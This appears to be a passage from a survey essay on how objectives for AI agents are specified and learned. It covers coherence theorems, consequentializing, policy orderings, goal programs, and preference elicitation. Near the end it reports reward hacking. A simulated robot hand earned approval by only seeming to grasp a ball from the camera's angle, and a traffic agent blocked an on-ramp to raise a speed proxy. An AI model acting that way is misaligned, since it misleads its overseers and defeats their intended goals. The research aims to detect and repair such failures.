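The usual way to give the claim content is to restrict step 3, so that only some functions of trajectories count as utilities. Suppose the traveller's utility may depend only on the final city and the money left, and more money is always better. Then the circuit can never be optimal, because staying in San Francisco leaves the traveller in the same city with $150 more. Both conditions are necessary, because the circuit could be optimal if the utility could also depend on the route or could favour having less money.

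The environment with one state and two actions shows how much different restrictions exclude. If the agent has memory and acts twice, it can produce four sequences: aa, ab, ba and bb.

| What the utility may depend on | Sequences that can be the only optimum |
|---|---|
| the whole sequence | all four |
| the number of times the agent does a | aa and bb |
| the last action | none |

If utility depends only on the number of a's, "a, then b" always ties with "b, then a". If it depends only on the last action, any two sequences with the same last action tie.

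Restricting the utility to states of the world may exclude too many goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives the example of someone who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough information to tell whether the writer succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Another example is a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. No coherence theorem requires a utility to ignore the past.

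If a state includes every detail, the same restriction may also exclude nothing. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is slightly older and has new memories, so the state is never quite the same as before. Leaving memories out of the state is also a problem, because an agent that visits a bad place to learn something and then comes back would seem to have gained nothing.

People avoid these difficulties by ignoring details that don't seem important. If somebody refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, most observers would call that inconsistent, even though the person now remembers refusing the first offer. The post concludes that claims about coherence have content only if we describe outcomes by features that humans consider important, and that the standard theorems then no longer support those claims. It therefore recommends the openly subjective notion of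 goal-directedness instead. Its author later lost confidence in its two definitions of coherence, one based on states and one on trajectories, but still stands by the general argument.

Allowing only utilities that a short program can compute seems more objective. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices between two actions, and programs can be at most 50 bits long. There are 2^100 possible sequences of choices but fewer than 2^51 such programs, and each utility has at most one sequence as its only optimum. So fewer than one sequence in 560 trillion can be the only optimum of an allowed utility.

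However, this rule excludes complicated behaviour rather than aimless behaviour. If a short program can compute π, a slightly longer one can compute u, because it only has to run π and compare the actions. The policy "twitch at every step" therefore passes. A more promising test is whether the utility can be described much more briefly than the policy can be described directly. "Win the game" passes this test for a strong chess player, since the rules for choosing good moves are far longer than the rules of chess.

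### The same dispute in ethics

Consequentialists hold that an act is right exactly when no alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism agree with that theory about which acts are right. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 description of the method. If a theory forbids breaking promises, one counts a broken promise as a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, one gives its badness priority over everything else.

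The method works because philosophers can define an act's outcome as everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including the act itself, just as a trajectory includes the agent's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry describes a general version, the Footian Procedure, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of its forbidden alternatives. In effect, this gives 1 to what the theory permits and 0 to what it forbids. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible moral theory has a consequentialist version.

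Brown disagrees. He requires a single ranking of outcomes to determine what is right for every agent in every situation, and proves that a theory has such a ranking exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: what is right to choose from a given set of outcomes doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in some situation where both are available, then y is never right when x is available.

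Some familiar theories fail these conditions. Under one such theory, you may not violate someone's rights even to prevent two violations by somebody else. If the choice is between a world where only I violate a right and one where only you do, then under this theory each of us should choose the world where the other does it, so the theory isn't agent-neutral.

Brown's example against Dominance is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options have a well-being of 100, 80 and 120, the theory permits 100 and 120 but forbids 80, so a ranking must put 100 above 80. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, the theory permits both 100 and 80, so the same ranking must treat them as equal.

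The construction for policies avoids this problem because it allows a new utility for every environment. Both 100 and 120 could be acceptable under one utility in the first set of options, and both 100 and 80 under another in the second. A designer who used one utility for both sets would face the same contradiction as the moral theory. Even a new utility for each case can't represent a moral dilemma, because at least one of finitely many options always has the highest utility.

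Defenders of consequentializing reply that the ranking can differ between agents. Abe may rank an outcome where he keeps his promise and two others break theirs above one where he breaks his and they keep theirs. Brown objects that many rankings would then fit a theory equally well, since nobody's duty depends on how an outcome for Abe compares with an outcome for someone else. There would be no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise. This matters to a philosopher who wants to identify the good, but a designer can accept several utilities that recommend the same policy.

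The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes two replies about dilemmas. Dreier considers theories that allow dilemmas implausible, while Martin Peterson suggests a cyclic ranking, in which each option ranks below some other option. Such a ranking isn't transitive, so no utility function can represent it. Others deny that consequentializing works even for standard theories. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics resist it, because a successful consequentialized version must give the same verdicts as the original theory and also be a substantive form of consequentialism.

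In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder says the more important question is whether philosophers should consequentialize a theory if they can. Dreier holds, in *In Defense of Consequentializing*, that theories that always give the same verdicts differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the line between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. Portmore thinks consequentialism has an appeal of its own. He wants the ranking to match what the agent ought to prefer, and would revise some verdicts to keep that match. Like the limits on the traveller's utility, this requirement gives the theory content because it prevents the ranking from simply copying the verdicts.

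Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can use decision theory when an agent is uncertain what will happen. But verdicts about cases where the outcome is certain don't determine how much risk is acceptable, just as the mining company's ranking of its yields didn't determine its best policy. So his approach also needs judgements about risk.

Philosophers can also rewrite consequentialist theories in non-consequentialist terms. For example, they can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by stipulating that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises happiness. So being able to rewrite a theory in consequentialist terms doesn't favour consequentialism. Similarly, anyone can describe a utility-maximising agent as following a rule that lists the best action after each history.

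The remaining disagreement is about whether a ranking of outcomes explains which acts are wrong. W. D. Ross argued that even if breaking promises is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. Portmore answers that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes, so the ranking explains the verdicts about acts. His answer requires a reason for the ranking that doesn't depend on those verdicts. There is no such reason for the utility u, which equals 1 on a trajectory only because π prescribes the actions in it.

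## Whether a ranking of policies is a specification

A policy ordering is open to the same objection as a utility that copies a policy. It can express every objective, but only because the designer has already decided how good each policy is and written that down. If the designer prefers red-blue to red-red, the ordering lists red-blue higher without including a reason. Such a list may only record the designer's opinion of each policy, without specifying a task.

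### Defining goals by behaviour

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes a version of this complaint about Abel and colleagues, who define a task by specifying which policies are acceptable or which are better than others. It starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If a policy defines the goal, little is left to compute. The agent can execute the policy, or someone can re-express it, for instance as a reward function.

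Suppose a robot moves around a hospital wing with ten rooms, and in each room it can go north, south, east or west. If the designer accepts only one deterministic policy, the list of ten actions that states the task is also its solution. If the task is instead to reach the charging room as quickly as possible, the robot has to learn the layout and plan a route to work out the ten actions.

The paper therefore defines goals as preferences over histories, without mentioning the environment. The environment determines which histories are possible and how likely each one is under a given policy. The agent has to work out which policy leads to the best histories.

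The complaint applies most clearly to a ranking that the designer writes out in full, because its first entry is already the best policy. But a designer can also define a ranking with a rule, such as "the sooner a policy reaches the charging room on average, the better." This rule ranks every policy, with those that may never arrive tied for last, and leaves all the planning to the robot. So the problem seems to be more with how a designer states a ranking than with rankings themselves.

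### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho borrow the linguists' distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. A reward of 7, like a single utility, means nothing by itself. In their view, a reward function is notation whose meaning is a preference over policies. A ranking of policies is what any reward function conveys, so it makes little sense to criticise a ranking as a poor substitute for a reward function.

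Different rewards can therefore have the same meaning. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time. Suppose she gives herself one point for every minute she is faster than the day before and loses nothing on slower days. She can then alternate between 30 and 29 minutes on her training route and earn a point every second day without getting fitter. If she also deducts a point for every minute she is slower, the alternation earns her nothing overall.

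Her corrected scheme is a case of potential-based reward shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an infinite trajectory with γ below 1, the additions cancel except for the first term:

(γΦ(s₀₊₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₀₊₂) − Φ(s₀₊₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy starts from the same distribution of states, so shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount. Abel and Ho cite the result that shaping preserves the best behaviour, and the equal shift means it also preserves the rest of the ranking.

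Two notations with nearly the same meaning can still differ in how useful they are. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" recommend much the same behaviour, but Abel and Ho point out that the second is easier to plan for, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly criticise reducing every goal directly to a reward function.

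Abel and Ho list eleven goal languages and assess each one for what it can express and what it makes easy. Markov rewards, for example, can express less than many of the others but support dynamic programming, which uses the Bellman equation to compute values efficiently. The list doesn't include written-out policy orderings. Abel and Ho, like Subramani and colleagues, use these orderings to compare what the other languages can express.

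This answers part of the objection. Theorists need policy orderings to compare notations, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that an ordering already states which policies are better. But a designer still needs a notation to write the objective in, and policy orderings can be very bad for that even if they work well for comparison. Abel and Ho acknowledge that work on preferences has so far largely left out questions about description length and computational complexity.

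### What fixes correctness

Computer scientists have long disagreed about what a specification is. According to *The Specification of 'Specification'* (Partridge and Galton, 1995), the term has no single agreed meaning that survives close scrutiny. In 2011, the philosopher Raymond Turner proposed a criterion, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*: "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact".

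Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, explains the idea with the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. This definition is a piece of mathematics, and it becomes a specification when somebody uses it to judge a program. If the program returns 3 for 12 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6, it is wrong and the programmer has to fix it.

The same definition can also serve as a theory. Suppose somebody finds an unfamiliar program and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. If the program returns 3 for 12 and 18, the guess is wrong, and they revise the guess rather than the program. If the definition were the program's specification, they would fix the program instead.

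By Turner's criterion, even a very long list of policies can be a specification if the designer treats it as the standard and, when the agent follows a poorly ranked policy, retrains the agent instead of moving that policy up the list. A utility that copies the agent's policy fails this criterion, and is a theory of the agent, if it is written after watching the agent and rewritten whenever the agent does something unexpected. The underlying reason, given in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that a machine could never malfunction if its actual behaviour defined its function. The entry quotes Saul Kripke's remark that a programmer might even intend to make use of melting wires, so whether melting counts as a malfunction depends on the design.

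The criterion is permissive because it concerns how people use a specification, not what it contains. But in Turner's account of where specifications come from, developers talk to clients, form a theory of what the clients want, and revise it until it is stable. Then they stop treating it as a theory and start judging the software by it. Turner, borrowing Wittgenstein's phrase, says the theory has been "hardened into a rule". Turner calls this sequence an idealisation, since developers may switch between the two attitudes throughout a project.

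A designer's judgments of particular policies come before the specification. They are evidence of what the designer wants, and a proposed rule should account for them. Treating the judgments themselves as the specification skips the step of looking for the reasons behind them.

### Five tests

These accounts suggest some tests of how much an objective adds to its author's verdicts. The table applies them to three objectives for the hospital robot: a written-out ranking of policies, a written-out list of scores for fixed-length trajectories, and the rule about reaching the charging room.

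| Test | Ranking of policies | Trajectory scores | Short rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it decide cases nobody judged? | no | policies yes, trajectories no | yes |
| Can it conflict with its author's verdict? | only through slips and cycles | yes, about policies | yes |
| Do its parts combine? | in limited ways | yes, on a common scale | yes, if its language allows it |
| Is it shorter than the list of its verdicts? | no | only for very short trajectories | yes |
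| Does it carry over to a new environment? | no | if only the probabilities change | if its terms still apply |

Turner uses greatest common divisors to show what it means to decide new cases. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries but doesn't include the pair 101 and 202, for which the definition gives 101. A written-out ranking is like the table, because it covers only the policies it lists. Trajectory scores are between the table and the definition, because they rank policies that the designer never considered. If two routes have utilities of 10 and 4, a policy that takes each half the time has an expected utility of 7, so it ranks above one that always takes a route with a utility of 6.

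An objective that ranks the options in new cases can rank them in ways its designer dislikes. Suppose a robot's quickest route to its charging room leads through a ward where patients are asleep. The objective ranks that route first, but the designer would prefer a detour. This conflict exposes a mistake in either the objective or the designer's judgment. The objective may need a condition about noise, or the designer may learn that the robot is too quiet to wake anybody and accept the route.

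In a written-out ranking, the position of that route is the designer's verdict. The list may contain a slip, or the designer may discover a cycle while compiling it and have to change at least one verdict. But once the list is consistent, nothing in it can give the designer a reason to reconsider an entry. If the designer later changes their mind, the new verdict replaces the old one but does not correct an error.

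Abel and Ho's main example of combining goals is a rat that wants a large piece of cheese. Under one goal it also wants a small blue piece on one side of the path, and under another it also wants a small pink piece on the other side. The best path for each goal bends towards its small piece. Averaging the two paths may take the rat straight to the large piece, missing both small ones. To collect all three pieces, the rat has to combine the goals before planning.

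Whole rankings preserve more information than best policies alone. The path that collects all three pieces might come second under both goals, and the rankings would then identify it as a compromise, but not show how good a compromise it is. Suppose the hospital's front corridor is the fastest and noisiest route, the back corridor is the slowest and quietest, and the middle one comes second for both speed and quiet. On scales from 0 to 10, the middle corridor might score 9 for each, for a total of 18, or 1 for each, for a total of 2, while the other two corridors each total 10. The two rankings are the same in both cases, but the middle corridor is the best choice overall only in the first. Scores can settle this if the designer decides how a point of speed compares with a point of quiet.

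### Why most rankings have no short description

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 deterministic stationary policies. The number of ways to put them in strict order is 1,048,576 factorial, so identifying one of these orders takes

log₂(1,048,576!) ≈ 19.5 million bits

Storing the ranking takes about 2.4 megabytes, or about 2.5 if ties are allowed. If the ranking must also cover policies that randomise, no finite list can contain them all.

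A Markov reward for the same environment needs 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Adding the discount factor makes 401 numbers, which take 25,664 bits at 64 bits each, about 1/760 as many as the strict ranking. If the transition probabilities are known, 40 numbers and a discount factor are enough, because only the average reward for each action in each state affects a policy's value.

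A table of trajectory scores can be even longer than the ranking. With 10 starting states and 40 combinations of action and next state at each step, there are 640,000 three-step trajectories. Their scores take up 41 million bits, about twice as much as the ranking. For five steps, the table needs just over a billion scores. However, the table also covers policies that randomise or use memory.

The Markov reward is short because it can't express most rankings. 25,664 bits can encode at most 2^25,664 different objectives, while there are about 2^19,500,000 strict rankings. Every notation is limited in this way, since there are fewer than 2^k descriptions shorter than k bits. So in any notation, fewer than one ranking in 500 million has a description even 30 bits shorter than the 19.5 million bits needed to identify it among all of them.

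The choice of language affects which rankings have short descriptions, but in any language most rankings have none. A designer could invent a language in which a favourite ranking has a one-letter name, but readers would then need a dictionary containing the whole ranking.

In a typical ranking, knowing how some policies are ranked doesn't help predict how others are. Two policies that differ only in a room the robot almost never enters might come first and last. Designers rarely want such a ranking. When they have a reason for ranking policies as they do, they can often describe the ranking briefly, as in the charging room example, where one quantity determines every policy's rank. So most of the expressive power that policy orderings add consists of rankings that nobody could write out and few people would want.

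Some policy rankings that no trajectory utility can express are still useful. "Reach A with probability at least one half" and "let the neighbour learn nothing about the owner's health" are two examples, and each fits in a sentence. Each also applies to cases its author never considered, and can conflict with the author's own verdicts. The weaknesses of written-out lists are therefore a reason to look for compact languages for ranking policies, such as the logics PCTL and HyperLTL, rather than to settle for trajectory utilities.

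### The next environment

The usual definition of expressive power doesn't measure whether an objective carries over to new environments. When Subramani and colleagues compare two formalisms, the designer may choose a new objective for each environment. A stricter definition would require that, for every objective in one formalism, a single objective in the other gives the same ranking in every environment. Ordinary rewards fail this stricter test for instructions such as "keep it possible to return to the start." A policy ordering for one environment needn't have any connection to the ordering for another.

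Suppose the robot can reach the charging room by a left corridor in three steps or by a right corridor in five. Both the short rule and the written-out ranking put the left corridor first. If someone then locks a door in the left corridor, the states, actions and policies stay the same, so the written-out ranking still formally applies. But it keeps the left corridor first even though the robot can no longer get through, while the rule now favours the right corridor. If someone instead adds an eleventh room, there are 4,194,304 deterministic policies, and the written-out ranking contains none of them.

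The designer could try to write a separate ranking for each environment in advance. But even if actions are deterministic, each of the 40 state-action pairs can lead to any of 10 rooms, so there are 10^40 possible environments.

Psychologists use a similar change to distinguish goals from habits. In an experiment that Abel and Ho describe, researchers move the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, the researchers take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal. Abel and Ho regard this ability to combine a goal flexibly with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

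It is hard to equate a goal with one ranking of policies, because the ranking combines what the designer wants with facts about one environment, and the two can't be separated by looking at the ranking alone. A better version of Abel and Ho's view would define a goal's meaning as the ranking it gives in each environment where it applies. A rule can determine all of these rankings, while a written-out ranking covers only one environment.

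Trajectory utilities can stay the same when only the probabilities change. If the door in the left corridor is locked 30% of the time, only the probabilities of the trajectories need recalculating. But a new room creates trajectories with no assigned utility. A rule that doesn't mention the environment may also stop expressing what the designer meant when the environment changes. For example, a designer might write "get to a green light" because a green light marks the charger, then move the robot to a building where green lights mark the exits.

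### Games written as programs

People can invent goals that do well on several of these tests. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to explore a simulated child's bedroom and make up a single-player game with a scoring system. In one of the 98 games in the resulting dataset, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

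The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program. Every program defines what the player must do and how to score it, and some also describe how to set up the room or when the game ends. An interpreter converts the program into a state machine, which steps through a recording of someone's play and computes a score. Each program is therefore a compact trajectory utility for finite trajectories. It can score play that the game's inventor never imagined, but it has the same limits as any other trajectory utility.

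According to the preprint by Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), participants could play their own game before finishing and change its rules, and the researchers analysed the revised version. This gave participants a chance to notice when a rule led to results they didn't like. The researchers also recorded 382 traces of people acting in the room, which they used partly to check their translations.

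The programs have many parts in common. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures, ignoring which objects a game uses. The five most common account for 47.5% of all occurrences, and the top three are enough to describe a simple game of throwing a ball into a bin. Another 63 structures occur only once. Participants seem to have built much of their games from a small stock of parts and added some unusual ones.

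To see whether these parts could form new goals, the researchers built a model that generates games. It learned to tell the 98 human games from randomly corrupted versions of them, using 89 features of the programs. An evolutionary search then altered and recombined programs, keeping the best one it found in each of many categories. This produced 2,000 games, which the researchers sorted by whether their category also contained a human game.

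In the preprint, 100 people rated samples of both kinds alongside human games, without knowing which were which. On seven questions, including how fun and how human-like a game was, the generated games from shared categories didn't differ significantly from the human ones. On a five-point scale, games from new categories scored 1.4 points lower than human games for human-likeness and 1.0 point lower for being easy to understand. Raters agreed only weakly, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two groups of games are equally good. Still, this is reasonable evidence that parts of human goals can be recombined into other goals that people recognise, at least when those goals are close to existing examples.

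Further away, the parts may fit together grammatically but not make sense. One generated game combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, for no apparent reason. A language can allow a designer to join two conditions that nobody would want together.

The study provides less evidence about new environments. A program about balls and a bin could apply in any room that has them, but the researchers expect that other kinds of goals would require changes to the language itself. *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (2025), a follow-up, applies the approach to objectives that people created in a physics game. The programs are short partly because the researchers alternated between translating games and extending the language to cover them, so the language's vocabulary contains some of the information about these games.

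They also left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex to model. Subjective and abstract goals are even harder to express as programs. Davidson and colleagues give the example "I want to do well in school", which has no obvious program. A student with that goal may still be able to compare two school years and tell which went better.

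## Eliciting a trajectory utility from people

Designers can fit a trajectory utility to judgments like the student's comparison of two school years. They show people courses of events and ask for comparisons or ratings. How much of the utility they recover depends on what they ask.

A choice between two trajectories shows which one a person ranks higher. Enough of these choices give a trajectory ordering, but they don't determine how the person weighs gambles. If the person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, choices between gambles also give a scale, because they can locate each trajectory's break-even probability.

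Ratings are hard to use directly as utilities because raters may use the numbers differently. Suppose one rater scores three trajectories, A, B and C, at 9, 6 and 0 out of 10, and another scores them at 10, 9 and 7. Both put B two thirds of the way from C to A, so they may well have the same utilities. But if the first rater scores only B and the second scores only C, C gets the higher raw score, 7 to 6. An analyst can rescale each rater's scores if each has rated enough trajectories, but equal steps on the scale may still represent unequal differences in utility. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object to five-point scales because a score of 5 doesn't mean "five times as good" as a score of 1.

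### From choice frequencies to utilities

People don't always agree about a pair of trajectories, and one person may choose differently on different days. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, uses this inconsistency to get a scale from simple choices. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

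A gap of zero gives 50%, and larger gaps give probabilities closer to 100%. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time.

1. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 between A and B, and ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 between B and C. If C has utility 0, then B has 2 and A has 3.
2. The gap between A and C is 3, so people should choose A over C about 95% of the time.
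3. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected utility of 3p. It ties with B when 3p = 2, so people should be indifferent between B and a 2/3 chance of A.

The designer can check the 95% prediction by asking for more choices of the same kind. If the true frequency is very different, no three utilities fit the model. The 2/3 prediction goes further beyond the data, because nobody has yet answered a question about a gamble.

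Suppose the designer now asks a gamble question, and people say they would give up B only for at least a 90% chance of A, with C otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 1 based on this answer, B is worth 0.9, and a policy that gives A with probability 0.75 and C otherwise is worth 0.75. The first scale ranks them the other way, with the policy worth 2.25 and B worth 2.

One possible reason is that the Bradley–Terry model measures utility in units of noise. If all the comparisons became twice as noisy, the frequencies would fall to 62% and 73% and the fitted gaps to 0.5 and 1, but B would still be two thirds of the way from C to A. Unequal noise can make that relative position wrong too. If A and B are long and hard to tell apart, so that comparing them is twice as noisy as comparing B and C, then 73% corresponds to a gap of 2, and B is actually halfway.

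Whitfill and Slocum give a starker example using a language model's answers. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Because the frequencies are almost the same, the preference model assigns the two improvements almost equal importance. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. The scale then depends on assumptions about how different pairs are related.

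Response times may help, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two barriers, and the person chooses the option at that barrier. A larger gap in reward makes the evidence drift faster, so choices become quicker and more consistent. If the analyst ignores response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

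Decision times add the most information when choices are nearly unanimous. With the barriers one unit from the starting point, people choose the better option 99.8% of the time at a drift of 3 and more than 99.99% of the time at a drift of 6. Few datasets could distinguish these frequencies, but the average decision takes half as long at the higher drift. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that when choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1, small errors in the learned utilities can have large effects.

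However, people can answer quickly even when little is at stake. They can spot a spelling mistake in a second and may need a minute to recognise bad medical advice. The distance to the barriers also depends on the task and on how cautious the person is, so a slow answer may just come from a careful rater.

### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Even a perfect measure of how strongly a person prefers one consequence to another might not match their choices between gambles. *Relative Risk Aversion* explains that these choices depend on both strength of preference and attitude to risk, and that the usual measures of risk attitude mix the two. Someone may feel that the step from C to B is twice as large as the step from B to A, and still be cautious enough to choose B for certain over a gamble with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C.

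*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which a utility derived from gambles can also measure strength of preference. One key assumption is that how much better one act is than another in a given state of the world doesn't depend on what both acts would yield in other states. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* provides some evidence that the two quantities differ in practice, from a field study that measured both in 253 farmers facing price risk.

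In principle, a trajectory utility should be measured on the scale that gambles give, because a policy is a gamble over trajectories and its value is an expected utility. People may misjudge probabilities, though, so a surprising answer could come from misreading the gamble rather than from caution. Gamble questions are also slow, since placing one trajectory to within a percentage point takes seven questions if each answer halves the range of possible break-even probabilities.

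### Whole trajectories and segments

Showing people short trajectory segments is one way to get more from each answer. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) describes the common procedure. People compare pairs of segments, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and the agent learns a policy for that reward. Paul Christiano and colleagues made this approach well known in 2017.

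The procedure assumes that value adds up over steps, so that a clip has a value of its own. This need not hold for a general trajectory utility, because the value of a clip can depend on the rest of the trajectory. In the hospital example, a clip might show the agent giving Ben the dose on the ward. Whether that was right depends on a coin toss that happened before the clip began, so someone who sees only the clip can't tell.

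People may not judge clips by their total reward even when the true objective is a Markov reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step before it reaches its charger. In one ten-step clip it heads straight for the charger but doesn't reach it, and in another it stands still. Both clips total −10, but most people would presumably prefer the first because the robot ends up closer to the charger.

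In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use comparisons of whole trajectories rather than segments. They cite earlier experiments in which regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available, predicted people's choices between segments better than the sum of rewards did. Calculating regret took too much computation for their tasks, so they simulated answers from total reward. They avoided segments because such answers would be unrealistic there. Regret and total reward give the same answers for whole trajectories if the environment is deterministic and the two trajectories begin and end in the same states.

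Their method starts from a proxy, a human-written reward function that may be wrong. The agent learns a policy for the proxy, and raters compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates earlier human decisions. The algorithm then learns a correction to add to the reward for each transition. It is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where the proxy already ranks trajectories as the raters do. Where the rankings differ, it favors lowering the rewards in the rejected trajectory over raising those in the preferred one, because many bad proxies reward something too much. The agent then learns a new policy from the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

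One of the four test tasks was to keep traffic flowing where a side road joins a highway. The proxy rewarded a high average speed, so the agent's vehicles blocked the on-ramp to keep the highway traffic moving fast. The other tasks were setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and watering tomatoes in a small grid. At the numbers of comparisons tested, the repair method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on all four tasks.

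The drawback of comparing whole trajectories is that each answer gives little information about which steps mattered. A trajectory in the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps, and an answer indicates only that one trajectory was better than another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the noise in their results. Ten-step clips would far more quickly narrow down which steps mattered, if the assumption about value behind using clips were true.

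The researchers simulated all the answers, so the experiments test the learning method but not whether a person could compare two such long trajectories. The result is also still a Markov reward, because the correction applies to single transitions. To get a general trajectory utility, a designer must ask about whole trajectories and also fit a model that can depend on the whole trajectory.

### What the answers leave open

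A finite set of answers usually fits many utilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, represent each answer as a constraint on the unknown reward and call the rewards that satisfy all the constraints the feasible set. They observe that most existing methods choose an arbitrary reward from this set and act as if it were the true one. They instead choose whatever does best in the worst case over the set.

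Although they assume that rewards accrue at each step, the same approach works for a trajectory utility. Suppose A has utility 1, C has utility 0, and the designer knows only that B is somewhere in between. The agent can choose B for certain, an even gamble on A and C, or any mixture of these. If B is worth 0, choosing B loses 0.5 compared with the gamble. If B is worth 1, the gamble loses 0.5 compared with B. Choosing B half the time and the gamble half the time limits the loss to 0.25 in either case.

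Now the designer learns that people prefer B to a 40% chance of A, so the utility of B is at least 0.4. The agent can limit its worst-case loss to about 0.083 by choosing B with probability 5/6. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the answers for a given purpose. Here, one answer reduces it from 0.25 to about 0.083, although the utility of B could still be anything from 0.4 to 1. For another purpose, the same answer might not reduce it at all.

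The answers also do not determine the utility's zero point or unit, which is harmless. A bigger problem is that most trajectories may never be compared. With ten possible transitions and twelve steps, there can be a trillion trajectories, and a million comparisons involve at most 0.0002% of them. If the utility can be any function, the answers place no constraint on the rest. If it is a sum of Markov rewards, answers about one trajectory also constrain others that share its transitions.

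If rewards are additive, people's judgments can set the utility scale without comparisons of gambles, because people can trade off events within a trajectory. For example, they might say that one parcel delivered on time is as good as three rooms cleaned. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, the order of all conceivable trajectories determines their returns up to the choice of zero point and unit. This is why, as Skalse and Abate proved, no Markov reward can reproduce a risk-averse version of the return. For a general trajectory utility, the order doesn't determine the scale, even if people compare every pair of trajectories.

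### When raters misjudge what happened

Raters can be wrong about what they are judging, although the discussion so far has assumed they are not. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it. The raters approved, so the agent got positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

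Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the feedback to what the rater believed had happened. They describe each trajectory ξ by a list of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and let R(f) be how much the rater cares about feature f. If λ(ξ, f) is how strongly the feature is really present, and ε(o, f) is how strongly a rater who sees the observation o believes it to be present, then

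- the true utility is u(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, f) · R(f)
- the rater's score is Σ ε(o, f) · R(f)

The trajectory utility can be any weighted sum of the features, and it doesn't have to split into rewards for single steps. Suppose a rater gives the misleading video a score of 10 because the hand seems to have grasped the ball. If the designer knows this, they can infer that a grasp is worth 10 and that the trajectory itself is worth 0, because there was no grasp.

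Knowing the raters' beliefs isn't always enough to infer their utility. Suppose they also care whether a grasp is gentle, and in every video they believe they are seeing a gentle grasp, which they score at 10. The grasp might be worth 7 and the gentleness 3, or the grasp 2 and the gentleness 8, so the utility of a rough grasp remains unknown. Their score for one more video, in which they believe the grasp is rough, would determine it. No extra video is needed if rough grasps can't happen in the environment. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs together cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

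Finding out what raters believe is the hard part. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use, let alone an exact model of their beliefs. They show that a broader model can be good enough if it can represent everything the exact model would, and they suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. This suggestion is preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

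If every trajectory had its own feature, the weighted sum could represent any utility, but raters would have to form as many independent beliefs as there are trajectories. A short list of features makes the problem manageable by assuming that nothing else matters to the rater.

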